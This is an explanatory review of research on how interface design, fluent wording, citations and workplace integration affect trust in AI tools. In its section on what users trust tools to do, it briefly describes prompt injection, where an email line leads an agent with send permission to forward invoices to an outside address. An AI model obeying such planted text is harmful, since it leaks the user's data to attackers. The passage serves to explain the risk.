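# How interface design, workplace integration and default settings affect trust in AI tools

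## What trust calibration means and how it is measured

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a tool and how much it deserves that trust for the task at hand. Psychologists and engineers studied it with autopilots and factory controllers long before AI chatbots appeared. It matters for AI tools because people often cannot observe the qualities they depend on, so they judge by what they can see.

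A company might offer its staff the same language model in two forms. One is a bare test page with a text box, a button and unformatted output. The other is a side panel in a finished office application, which carries the supplier's logo, arranges replies under tidy headings and is already on when an employee opens a document. The model gets the same questions wrong and has the same security weaknesses in both places, but an employee who rechecks every figure from the test page may still paste the panel's figures straight into a report.

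Logos, headings and default settings are cues, meaning visible features from which users infer qualities they cannot observe. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) base their account of trust in AI on the distinction between such cues and the attributes of the underlying model. They argue that users often process cues by rule of thumb, so a dishonest designer can gain trust that the model does not deserve, and a well-meaning one can do so by accident.

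### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on industrial automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (relying on it too much), its disuse (neglecting it) and its abuse (designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance). They noted that disuse commonly follows false alarms. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

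These are failures of reliance, which is behavior such as accepting an output, approving an action or delegating a task. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent (a machine or a person) will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they could lose something. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system and still do the job by hand because engaging the system takes more effort than it saves.

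Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They also show how behaviour can mislead an observer about trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Together, the two definitions describe trust in a tool as a belief that it will do what its user needs and a willingness to depend on it.

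Trustworthiness is a property of the person or system being trusted. Mayer and colleagues break it into ability (skill within some domain), integrity (keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts) and benevolence (wanting to do good to that person). They wrote about people in organisations, and a program has no goodwill, so Lee and See match these factors to performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). An AI tool is trustworthy to the extent that it is actually accurate, secure and faithful to the user's request.

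Trust is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do. Trust that exceeds the tool's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity, that matter a good deal for AI. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A user who trusts an excellent tool and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function and moment or to the system as a whole. Someone who lets an assistant calculate a tax bill because it has polished fifty emails has low functional specificity. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about people, using the example of a gifted analyst whom nobody would send to make contact with an important customer.

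### What users trust an AI tool to do

Many AI tools are now agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as sending email, editing files or running commands. An agent's permissions determine which files it can open and which actions it can take. Before some actions, it may show a permission prompt, a request that the user approve or refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a document, email or web page to make an agent act against the user's interests. This can work because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so it may treat the planted text as an instruction. For example, if an employee asks for a summary of the inbox and one message contains a line about forwarding recent invoices to an outside address, an agent with permission to send mail may forward them.

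A user may trust a tool to give correct answers, protect data and stay within its task. A tool can do one of these well and fail at another. For example, an assistant may summarise an inbox flawlessly but also forward invoices without being asked.

Trust seems to follow quality fairly well when users can easily check an answer, for example by adding up a column again or running a piece of code. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (2021), Ingram, Moreton and colleagues showed 74 people, mostly students, 160 images with labels from an image classifier. Trust depended mainly on whether the label was right, although image quality also mattered (half the trials used blurred and cropped images). Anyone can see at a glance whether a label fits a clear picture. Checking is harder for someone who wants a summary of a long contract because they have no time to read it.

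Users can see almost nothing that shows how well an AI tool protects their data. A reply looks the same whether the supplier deletes the underlying text or keeps it for years, and whether or not an outsider has obtained a copy. Leaks are discovered late, if ever. An insecure tool that nobody happens to attack can go a month without a known leak, just as a secure one would, so people learn little about a tool's security from ordinary use.

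A user can sometimes check whether an agent stayed within the task. A log of its actions may show that it opened a folder it didn't need, but the user has to find and read the log. The finished summary looks the same whether or not the agent opened that folder.

### When code felt secure and was not

Programming illustrates the problem well because code can run perfectly and still be open to attack. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, a series of security-related tasks. Thirty-three had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 worked without one; everyone could search the web. The share of fully secure answers was lower with the assistant in four of the five tasks analysed: 21% against 43% for encrypting text, 3% against 21% for signing a message, 12% against 29% for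 confining file access to one folder, and 36% against 50% for adding an entry to a database. Results for the fifth task, in C, were mixed.

On every task, however, participants with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. One participant's session shows how this can happen. The assistant produced code for signing messages that worked once the participant added a missing import. The participant submitted the code after it passed the correctness tests they had written, but it was insecure, and those tests could not have revealed that.

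The evidence that the assistant made the code worse is weaker than the study's title suggests. In a regression that pooled all the tasks and controlled for security training, student status and programming experience, the effect of the assistant just missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.056). When the tasks were analysed separately, none of the five effects passed the stricter threshold the researchers set for multiple comparisons. Perry and colleagues also report that participants with secure answers trusted the assistant less than those with insecure ones, with average ratings of 1.0 against 3.53 on the signing task and 1.5 against 4.0 on the folder task. But only one of 33 people gave a secure answer on the signing task, and only four did on the folder task. The pattern may also reflect prior knowledge, since people who understand security are likely both to write safer code and to doubt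 the assistant.

Codex is several generations old and later assistants write better code, but a study of a later assistant found the same gap between felt and actual security. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers each completed one Java task with GitHub Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, and a different one without AI. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to obtain authorised access to a Gmail inbox. Copilot improved how well the code worked but did not significantly improve its security. Many developers did not recognise that their finished code was insecure, although the researchers had told them that they would evaluate security.

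Other experiments that Mousavi and colleagues review had mixed results. One, with 58 students using Codex, found an increase of at most 10% in critical security bugs. Another, with 25 students and professionals using Copilot, found better security only on the more complex problem. The evidence still supports the more modest claim that a programmer's sense of having written secure code is a poor guide to whether they have.

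### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

Calibration needs numbers, and the obvious number, how often people accept what a tool offers, is a bad one. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ana accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Ben accepts all 80 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Each of them accepts 90 answers. Yet Ana's overreliance, the share of wrong answers that she accepts, is 14 out of 20, or 70%, while Ben's is 50%. Ana also has some underreliance, since she rejects 4 of the 80 right answers, and Ben has none. (The approval rate for an agent's actions has the same defect.)

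Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence, splits such results into two parts. The idea is that every answer leaves the user with some impression of its quality. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two sets overlap, and the user accepts whatever clears a personal threshold. Let H be the share of good items that the user accepts and F the share of bad items that the user accepts. Then

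d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The quantity d′ measures discrimination, or how well the user tells good from bad. At zero the user accepts both at the same rate. The criterion c measures acceptance bias, the general readiness to accept whatever the quality, and a negative value means a lean towards accepting.

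Ben accepted every right answer, which causes a problem because z(1) is infinite. A common correction is to add half a case to the number accepted and one to the total before dividing. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used it to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. The table below applies this correction throughout. The first two rows show the results for Ana and Ben, and the other rows show what might happen to Ana's if only the look of the tool changed.

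| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 76 | 14 | 70% | 1.10 | −1.05 |
| Ben | 80 | 10 | 50% | 2.50 | −1.25 |
| Ana, polished panel | 78 | 16 | 80% | 1.08 | −1.33 |
| Ana, bare test page | 70 | 10 | 50% | 1.13 | −0.56 |

A polished layout that appears around right and wrong answers alike doesn't help Ana tell them apart. It can move her threshold, and so change c, but it can't directly raise her d′. (The small differences in her d′ come from rounding to whole answers.) On the bare page her overreliance falls to Ben's level, but she also rejects ten right answers, while Ben rejects none. A researcher who measured only overreliance would report a success. A cue can still affect discrimination indirectly, if it leads a user who feels safe to stop checking answers or one who feels uneasy to start.

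A negative c does not prove overtrust either, because leaning towards acceptance is sensible when four in five answers are right. Ana makes 18 wrong decisions in her original setting, 18 with the polished panel and 20 on the bare page, so the polish does no harm if all errors count equally. But if accepting a bad item is worse than rejecting a good one, as it usually is when the bad item would send a confidential file to a stranger, the polish is harmful.

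Real users are often less accepting of AI advice than Ana. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. The AI advice was right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgement and was right, people switched to its answer in only 34% of cases; when it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80%. Those rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, which means that people were weak at telling good advice from bad and leaned towards rejecting it. Berger and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their own signal detection model. Making these people trust AI less would reduce some overreliance, but it would also lead them to reject even more good advice.

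### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

Researchers most often measure trust by asking people how much they trust a tool. However carefully the question is worded, the answers alone can't show whether that trust is calibrated, because calibration depends on how well trust matches the tool's performance. A rating of 7 out of 10 may be too high for one tool and too low for another. Researchers also need to know how the tool performed, preferably on the same cases that the respondent saw.

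In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around that requirement. They showed each of 418 people in the UK 15 skin-lesion images with an AI system's predictions, and varied how often the predictions in each set were right. They measured calibration as the gap between a participant's ratings and the system's actual performance on that participant's set. They also asked separately about trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and participants had trouble distinguishing the three. If people confuse such closely related concepts, a single question about trust in "the AI" probably also mixes trust that it will answer correctly, protect data and stay within its task.

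People's stated trust in AI also differs from how they act. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 14 developers based on interviews and coding sessions, most said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, and most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. These answers would make them look wary on a questionnaire, but in the coding sessions none of them mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two caught a security problem on their own.

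Measures based on behaviour also have a limitation. If a user already thinks the answer is B and the assistant also answers B, accepting it doesn't show whether the user relied on the assistant, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Some of Ana's 76 correct acceptances may be of this kind. A design that avoids this problem records the user's own answer, shows the advice, then records the final answer, and counts changes of mind separately for good and bad advice. This fits the definition of appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference, given in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance.

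All of these measures require knowing when the AI was right. Experts can judge that for skin lesions and Java code. To measure whether people's trust is calibrated on data protection or on an agent staying within its task, researchers usually have to plant the bad items, for instance by adding a harmful request to the agent's ordinary ones, because nobody knows how many occur in everyday use.

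## How appearance, fluent wording and displayed features change trust

An employee who asks an assistant to summarise a twenty-page contract can see at once that the summary has clear headings, good grammar and page references, but can't tell whether it leaves out a penalty clause without reading the contract. These visible features suggest that the tool is carefully made, so the employee may assume it also keeps confidential files secure, although the summary's presentation has no bearing on where the supplier stores the contract or who can read it.

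Sundar, a communication researcher, uses the term "cue route" for judging a system by its visible features. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, contrast this with his "action route", in which people judge a system by using and controlling it themselves. Using an assistant can correct a false impression of its arithmetic, but ordinary use reveals little about data protection, so a cue may be the only evidence the user ever has about it.

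Drawing on dual-process theories, Liao and Sundar say that people rely on rules of thumb mostly when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the content closely. Sundar's earlier work on websites lists 29 such rules, for example that a page with many links must be thorough, or that a page other people recommend must be good.

These rules are often sensible. A company that proofreads its manuals may well test its products too. But a cue is a better basis for trust if it would change when the quality did. Liao and Sundar describe a test from earlier work on trust in AI, which is to change how trustworthy the model is and see whether users' trust changes with it. If it does, the trust is warranted. An accuracy figure that the supplier measures again after every update would fall if the model got worse, so trust based on it could pass the test. A logo or a tidy layout would look the same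 even if the model got worse.

### Website design, padlocks and seals

Researchers studied much of this with websites twenty years ago. Fogg and colleagues asked about 2,500 people to compare pairs of live sites and comment on their credibility. The researchers sorted the comments into 18 types of cue. People mentioned the look of the design most often, in nearly half of the comments. Comments show what people notice and are willing to report, which isn't quite the same as what changes their minds, and Fogg's team did not alter any site's design to test whether it changed people's judgments.

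Metzger and colleagues ran focus groups with 109 people, who described similar shortcuts. Participants trusted names they recognised and sites that others recommended, and they grew suspicious when a site tried to sell them something or wasn't what they expected. So cues can also produce undeserved distrust, and a clumsy layout may put people off a sound service.

The browser padlock shows how an accurate symbol can mislead people. For years, browsers displayed it beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. It meant that outsiders couldn't read or alter data on its way to the site, but not that whoever ran the site was honest. In *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), Google's Chrome team reported that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research correctly understood what the padlock meant. It added that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords,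 use encrypted connections and so also showed the padlock. Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon later that year.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006), Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, were more likely to be untrustworthy than other popular sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, which ran automated tests for spam and harmful downloads. By that measure, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a stricter certifier, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

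A short calculation shows how a seal can come to point the wrong way. Suppose that 10 of 100 online shops are dishonest. What a visitor learns from a seal depends on how often the dishonest shops display it compared with the honest ones:

odds of dishonesty given the seal = odds of dishonesty before × (share of dishonest shops that display it ÷ share of honest shops that display it)

| How shops get the seal | Honest shops displaying it (of 90) | Dishonest shops displaying it (of 10) | Share of sealed shops that are dishonest |
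|---|---|---|---|
| Costly inspection | 72 | 1 | 1.4% |
| Free to all, and all take it | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Free to all, but dishonest shops want it more | 54 | 10 | 15.6% |

If a dishonest shop would have to pass an inspection to get the seal, the seal cuts the risk from 10% to 1.4%. Once anyone can have the seal, visitors learn nothing from it. If well-known honest shops then stop getting it while dishonest ones still need the reassurance it gives, the seal becomes a mild warning, which is roughly what Edelman found. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend "expensive cues", which take resources for a tool's creators to provide.

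A professional-looking interface used to be a moderately expensive cue because it took designers to make, but it no longer is. Mao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write the code for a convincing assistant panel for their experiment, in the usual style of such panels. Reassuring users about security costs even less. Zieglmeier and Lehene (2021), in *Designing Trustworthy User Interfaces*, a review with a small user study, advise designers who want users to feel secure to display details such as a note that the system is encrypting data. They acknowledge that this doesn't change what the code does. The note may be useful if the encryption is real, but a supplier with no encryption could display the same one.

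### Visual polish and correctness

Few experiments have varied an AI tool's appearance and accuracy separately, which is necessary to test whether appearance can make up for wrong answers. *eXtended Artificial Intelligence* (Wienrich and Latoschik, 2021) varied both in a virtual reality experiment with 30 students. Each student answered 40 hard quiz questions. They had ten seconds to choose an answer, then heard an AI adviser's recommendation and could switch. The adviser was always right for some students and right 75% of the time for the others. Every student saw the adviser both as a plain white sphere and as a sphere with a patterned metallic surface, meant to look more complex.

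Correctness had the main effect on the ratings that matter most for reliance. Students with the perfect adviser rated it as more competent, more trustworthy and less risky, and the difference in correctness accounted for about half of the variation in trust (partial η² = 0.50). Appearance accounted for about 2%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). It did affect friendliness ratings, which were higher for the plain sphere. (These figures match the paper's text only if the correctness and appearance headings in its results table are swapped.) Wienrich and Latoschik also report that the metallic sphere seemed less risky, but the p-value was 0.16, and this counts as a finding only because they accepted anything below 0.2 as a trend. At that threshold, one in five comparisons would count as a trend even if there were no effect.

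This is evidence against the idea that looks overwhelm everything else, but it is weak evidence about the contract summary. The students learned after every question whether the final answer was right, so they didn't need to judge the adviser's quality by its appearance. A patterned sphere is also not much like a finished product. Each student saw both spheres, which makes the comparison more sensitive, but 30 people are still too few to rule out a small effect.

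Zieglmeier and Lehene's user study tested something closer to ordinary software but is harder to interpret. They built two versions of a dashboard that shows people who has accessed their data. One followed their advice for gaining trust, with matching colours, legible buttons, a welcome message and a meter for password strength. The other went against that advice. They conclude that such measures can foster trust. However, they had only 12 participants, all of whom saw the better version first, so the second may have seemed worse by comparison. The versions differed in usefulness as well as looks, and someone who trusts a dashboard more because its buttons are legible isn't necessarily making a mistake.

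The clearest causal evidence on attractiveness comes from charts. *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, a review of 65 papers by Wall, Matzen and colleagues, cites experimental work in which more attractive visualisations, such as those with vibrant colours, gained more trust. They call any display that raises trust without a meaningful connection to the underlying model or data "trust junk". They add that it may sometimes do good, much as decoration can make a chart easier to remember. Like Ana's polished panel, trust junk makes people more willing to accept answers without helping them tell good ones from bad. That can still help someone who was too wary, so an accurate tool with a clumsy prototype might deserve a more attractive design.

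### Fluent and confident wording

Fluent prose used to be a fairly good sign of competence, because a person who could write three clear paragraphs on contract law usually knew something about the subject. But language models write just as fluently when the content is wrong as when it is right, so fluency improves the reader's impression of wrong content as well as right content.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), participants read language models' answers to questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. When the explanations used the models' default wording, participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The models' internal probabilities also separated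 right answers from wrong ones better than participants did, but the default wording did not convey that information.

Stated confidence has a similar effect. Wall and colleagues describe studies in which people were more likely to believe a result when the model indicated high confidence in it, and sometimes changed their own assessment to match, even when the model was wrong. Unlike polish, stated confidence can be informative if the model is right more often when it expresses more confidence, but this information is lost when the wording is equally assured throughout.

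### Citations that few readers check

A citation looks like a much better cue than a nice font, because a reader can follow it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer more, and whether the quality of the citation matters. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people online. Each asked ten questions of their own, read answers of at most three sentences from ChatGPT (running GPT-4), and rated their trust from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and the web address showed only when a participant hovered over a number.

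In the "valid" condition, the researchers ran each finished answer through a Google search and attached the top results. These pages were relevant, but the model had not used them to write the answer. In the "random" condition, the links came from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax.

Answers without citations had an average rating of 7.73. One citation raised this to 8.10 and five raised it to 8.17, but the difference between one and five was not significant. Both gains were small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The analysis also overstates their certainty, because the published code treats about 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person, when each participant gave about ten.

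Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that the gain from citations held even when the citations were random, but their results support this less firmly than the abstract suggests. In their regression, having citations adds 0.39 points and having random ones subtracts 0.27, which leaves answers with random citations about 0.13 points above answers with none. They report no test of whether that difference is distinguishable from zero. The only direct comparison they report is limited to answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, no better than answers without citations.

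The 0.27-point penalty is puzzling because random and valid citations looked identical until a participant moved the mouse over a number, and participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. For these answers alone to lower the average by 0.27 points, each would have had to lose nearly 3 points, but the checked answers with random citations scored only about half a point below the average for cited answers. Chance differences between the 87 people who had random citations and the 110 who had valid ones seem a more likely explanation. If so, random citations raised trust about as much as valid ones among readers who didn't check them.

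Checking citations was associated with lower trust. Ding and colleagues think this is because people check when they already have doubts, which fits a philosophical account of trust as the willingness not to monitor someone. But a disappointing web address could also lower a rating, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. Participants shown five citations were much more likely to check at least one (59 of 101, against 24 of 96 shown a single citation), though a row of five numbers is easier to touch with the mouse by accident. More surprisingly, people who had uncovered a random citation did not trust the next few answers significantly less.

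The researchers did not score the answers for accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was a mistake. GPT-4 probably got most short factual questions right. The value of citations as a cue depends on someone checking them, and in this experiment nine answers in ten went unchecked. A supplier could attach irrelevant links to every reply, and most readers wouldn't notice from the page alone.

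### Displayed functions and rationales

Many assistants display their range of functions through rows of buttons or separate panels for each task, and many explain their answers. Mao and colleagues tested both features in July 2026 with 270 Reddit users in the United States. Participants installed a browser extension that showed an "AI Assistant" panel beside a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines. Half saw a panel with one function, a summary of the post, while the other half also saw topic tags and a fact-check. A label in both versions gave the number of functions. Some participants in each half also saw a short rationale in a box headed "Why this analysis". The researchers had written all the text in advance and checked its accuracy, so everyone in a given condition saw the same text.

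Participants then rated how many things the assistant could do, how intelligent and human-like it seemed, and how much they trusted its ability, integrity and benevolence (whether it had their interests in mind). Showing three functions raised ratings of how many things the assistant could do by about 0.8 standard deviations. No other main effect of either feature was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rationale had almost no effect on how intelligent the assistant seemed, although three-quarters of the participants who were shown it noticed it.

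In Mao and colleagues' study, the three-function panel raised perceived intelligence by 0.13, which was not statistically significant after the correction. People who saw the assistant as versatile also tended to see it as intelligent (β = 0.60), and if that whole correlation were causal, the panel should have raised perceived intelligence by about 0.24 on the same scale. People who saw the assistant as intelligent also trusted it more on all three measures, so a company that had only surveyed its customers might have concluded that adding buttons would make its assistant seem more intelligent and therefore more trustworthy. Some people probably just think well of AI assistants and rate them highly on everything.

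The null result is strong evidence against a large increase in trust from extra features or a short rationale, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Mao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of about half a standard deviation. Citations moved trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation in Ding's experiment, and an effect of that size could easily have gone undetected in this one. Every estimate for trust was positive. Three functions raised trust in the assistant's ability by roughly 0.2 of a standard deviation (p = 0.07), and the rationale raised perceived benevolence by about 0.3 (p = 0.02, before correction). The experiment also measured only first impressions of a single page, with nothing for participants to accept or reject.

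Wall and colleagues describe a placebo effect in one study, where explanations that gave no additional information raised trust as much as explanations that did. They also found studies in which explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it. These results needn't conflict. People may welcome any explanation when they have a decision to make and want a reason to follow the advice, but take little interest in one attached to a Reddit post they are reading for a survey.

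Knowing more about AI may not make users immune to such displays. In an exploratory analysis, the three-function panel raised the assistant's perceived versatility more among people who scored higher on a 17-question test of AI knowledge. The panel did show more functions, so their knowledge helped them read the cue correctly but did not make them ignore it.

### Warm tone, greetings and disclaimers

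In Mao and colleagues' data, people who saw the assistant as more human-like rated it higher on benevolence, but not reliably higher on ability or integrity, than people who found it equally intelligent but less human-like. This is again a correlation, but it fits an earlier experiment by Krämer and colleagues, in which a social cue in the interface affected only perceived benevolence. A warm tone may therefore persuade people that an assistant is on their side without changing how competent they think it is. That would be a problem with agents, because an agent's friendliness doesn't indicate whether it will serve its user or a stranger who has planted instructions in an email.

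Friendliness also has drawbacks. In another of Wienrich and Latoschik's experiments, people sorted packages alongside a simulated robot, which either worked in silence or made small talk about films and where they lived, but performed equally well either way. The experiment did not measure trust, but participants found the talkative robot more attractive and human-like, but also eerier, and reported more mental effort.

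*Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (Kereopa-Yorke, 2025) compares the earliest public interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok with their March 2025 versions, and shows that the assistants differ a good deal in manner. Google's assistant, then called Bard, introduced itself as a "creative and helpful collaborator", and its successor Gemini greeted a user with "Hello, Lisa". ChatGPT asked "What can I help with?", which is closer to how a tool might present itself. Disclaimers also shrank over the period. In 2022 ChatGPT's opening screen had a whole column on its limitations, but by 2025 Grok had one line of small text below the input box. Kereopa-Yorke argues that companies put winning trust, for commercial reasons, ahead of setting accurate expectations.

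The descriptions are useful, but the psychological and commercial conclusions are interpretation. Three people coded the screens and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), which shows that the coding scheme was clear to them. But the analysis included no users, so it can't show how a greeting or a small disclaimer affects trust. Screenshots also don't show why a company shortened a warning. It may have wanted to reassure customers, found that nobody read the column, or thought that the models had improved enough to need less of a warning.

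A language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Chat services commonly send the text to the screen as the model produces it, which is known as streaming, so the words appear gradually because the model is still writing. Kereopa-Yorke claims that the typing animation in chat interfaces has no connection with the computation, because the reply is complete before the first word appears. As a general statement, this is probably wrong. His only support is "technical observation", and he doesn't describe the method. The claim may be true of particular products, because a service can also hold back a finished reply and replay it at typing speed, or even out the pace. Anyone could check a given product by recording the network traffic to see whether the full reply arrives before the display begins.

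He makes a similar claim about the "Think" and "Reason" buttons, which he regards as a way to sell simulated deliberation. The buttons are certainly marketing, but models in reasoning modes do generate extra text before they answer, which takes real computation and often improves results on hard problems. The reasoning shown on the screen may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. A long, orderly chain of steps can still look like proof of care to a reader who hasn't checked any of them.

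Text that appears gradually may affect trust, whether it is being generated live or only animated to look that way. Kereopa-Yorke reports an experiment by Bhat (2024) in which 103 people used AI systems that either revealed their replies bit by bit or displayed them all at once. Gradual display raised ratings of competence, warmth and trustworthiness, but did not significantly change how effective people thought the system was. Live streaming does show that the model is working, but it doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct.

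He also cites Tang and colleagues (2023), who compared several ways of presenting an AI system's chest X-ray findings to radiologists. The radiologists were more accurate with plain text but preferred the version that added confidence scores and a coloured heatmap.

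## How building an AI assistant into workplace software changes trust and security

An assistant built into Word or Outlook benefits from any trust employees already have in the program, the company that makes it and the employer that installed it. Building it in also changes its security, because it can usually read an employee's email and files. A chatbot in a separate browser tab can't do that unless the employee connects it to a work account or pastes the material in. Adding an assistant to workplace software can therefore change both trust and security immediately, and not necessarily in the same direction.

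### Trust borrowed from companies and institutions

In *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (2003), a study of websites, the information systems researcher Katherine Stewart describes how people can base their initial trust in something unfamiliar on their trust in something related to it. A shopper who has never heard of an online shop may trust it because a company they know links to it, and more trust carries over if the two seem closely connected. An assistant that has Microsoft's name on it and opens inside a Microsoft program seems very closely connected to Microsoft, so people who trust Microsoft may trust the assistant before they have used it.

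Trust can also come from the setting. The sociologist Lynne Zucker (1986), in *Production of Trust*, called this institution-based trust. She used it to help explain how Americans came to do business with strangers as the economy grew, by relying on formal structures such as professional credentials and regulation. McKnight, Cummings and Chervany (1998), in *Initial Trust Formation in New Organizational Relationships*, applied the idea to people who trust each other a good deal when they first start working together. They split it into two beliefs. Structural assurance is the belief that safeguards such as contracts, rules and guarantees will protect you. Situational normality is the belief that all is well because things look as they should, as when a bank has professional-looking staff and a solid building.

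An employee who dislikes Microsoft may still trust Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, because they assume their employer's lawyers have read the contract. A colleague who has never thought about the contract may trust Copilot because Microsoft's other programs have always worked.

This evidence makes it plausible that building an assistant into familiar software raises trust in it, but no published experiment seems to have given office workers the same model, with the same answers, in different host products or under different suppliers' names. Mao and colleagues' panel sat beside a Reddit discussion in every condition, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of embedding it. The causal claim rests on studies of other technology, mostly websites. The size of the effect is unknown, and the weak effects of citations and extra functions on trust are a reason not to assume that it is large.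 Researchers could test the effect directly and fairly cheaply by showing the same mixture of right and wrong answers in a company's usual software and on an unbranded page, then measuring both d′ and c.

### What an employee can learn from familiar signs

A known brand is some evidence of security, because a supplier with thousands of business customers has a lot to lose from a leak and can afford a large security team. But most of what an employee knows about Microsoft comes from programs such as Word, which saves a document the same way every time, and that experience is a poor guide to whether a language model will invent a clause in a contract. Copilot also uses models trained by OpenAI and Anthropic rather than Microsoft. Suppliers know that existing trust is valuable. Microsoft, for example, promotes Agent 365, its product for supervising AI agents, as a way to govern them with "the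 infrastructure you already have and trust".

The usual sign-in establishes who the employee is but doesn't determine what the assistant will do with the files it can then open. The same familiar window can also give an outside company access. When an employee connects a new AI tool to a work account, Google or Microsoft displays a page asking whether the tool may read email or files. Clicking "allow" creates an OAuth grant, a standing permission that lets one online service use an account on another without knowing the password. The page belongs to Google or Microsoft, but the tool may come from a company the employee has only just heard of.

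Many organisations connect AI tools to their workplace software. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports usage data that Nudge Security, which sells software for tracking AI tools, collected from its customers. Of these organisations, 74% had at least one integration with Anthropic and 67% had one with OpenAI. Most of the links were OAuth grants, which last until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. The data travels directly between the two cloud services, so security software on the company network can't inspect it. In 2025 attackers stole tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' accounts with Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records.

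An AI button in a familiar program provides situational normality, but little other reason to trust it. The supplier can add the button in a routine update, so its position between "Review" and "View" is no evidence that anyone at the employee's company chose it. Jaime Blasco, Nudge Security's technology chief, similarly argues that ordinary project trackers and chat tools are becoming platforms for building agents, whether or not anyone decided that they should.

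The employer's approval ought to be the most informative sign of the four. An employee who can't inspect a supplier's security may reasonably assume that the IT department has done so. Approval is good evidence of security, like the costly seal in the earlier example of online shops, if the department examined the contract, the file permissions and the agent's settings, but not if it bought a licence because a competitor had one.

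One survey suggests that many approvals fall between those extremes. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey by Syskit, which sells software for governing Microsoft 365. Syskit questioned 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 governance at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. About three-quarters of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% of respondents said they had first thoroughly reviewed permissions and the risk of oversharing. "Skip" in the headline is a little unfair, because the remaining 57% includes organisations that did a partial review. Employees see the same approved button whether the review was partial or thorough.

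### From an employee's question to Copilot's answer

Oversharing means that more people can open a file than the organisation intended. A comic sketch posted on TikTok in December 2026 shows what this can lead to. An employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, asks how realistic the sketch is, which depends on what happens between Brenda's question and Copilot's reply.

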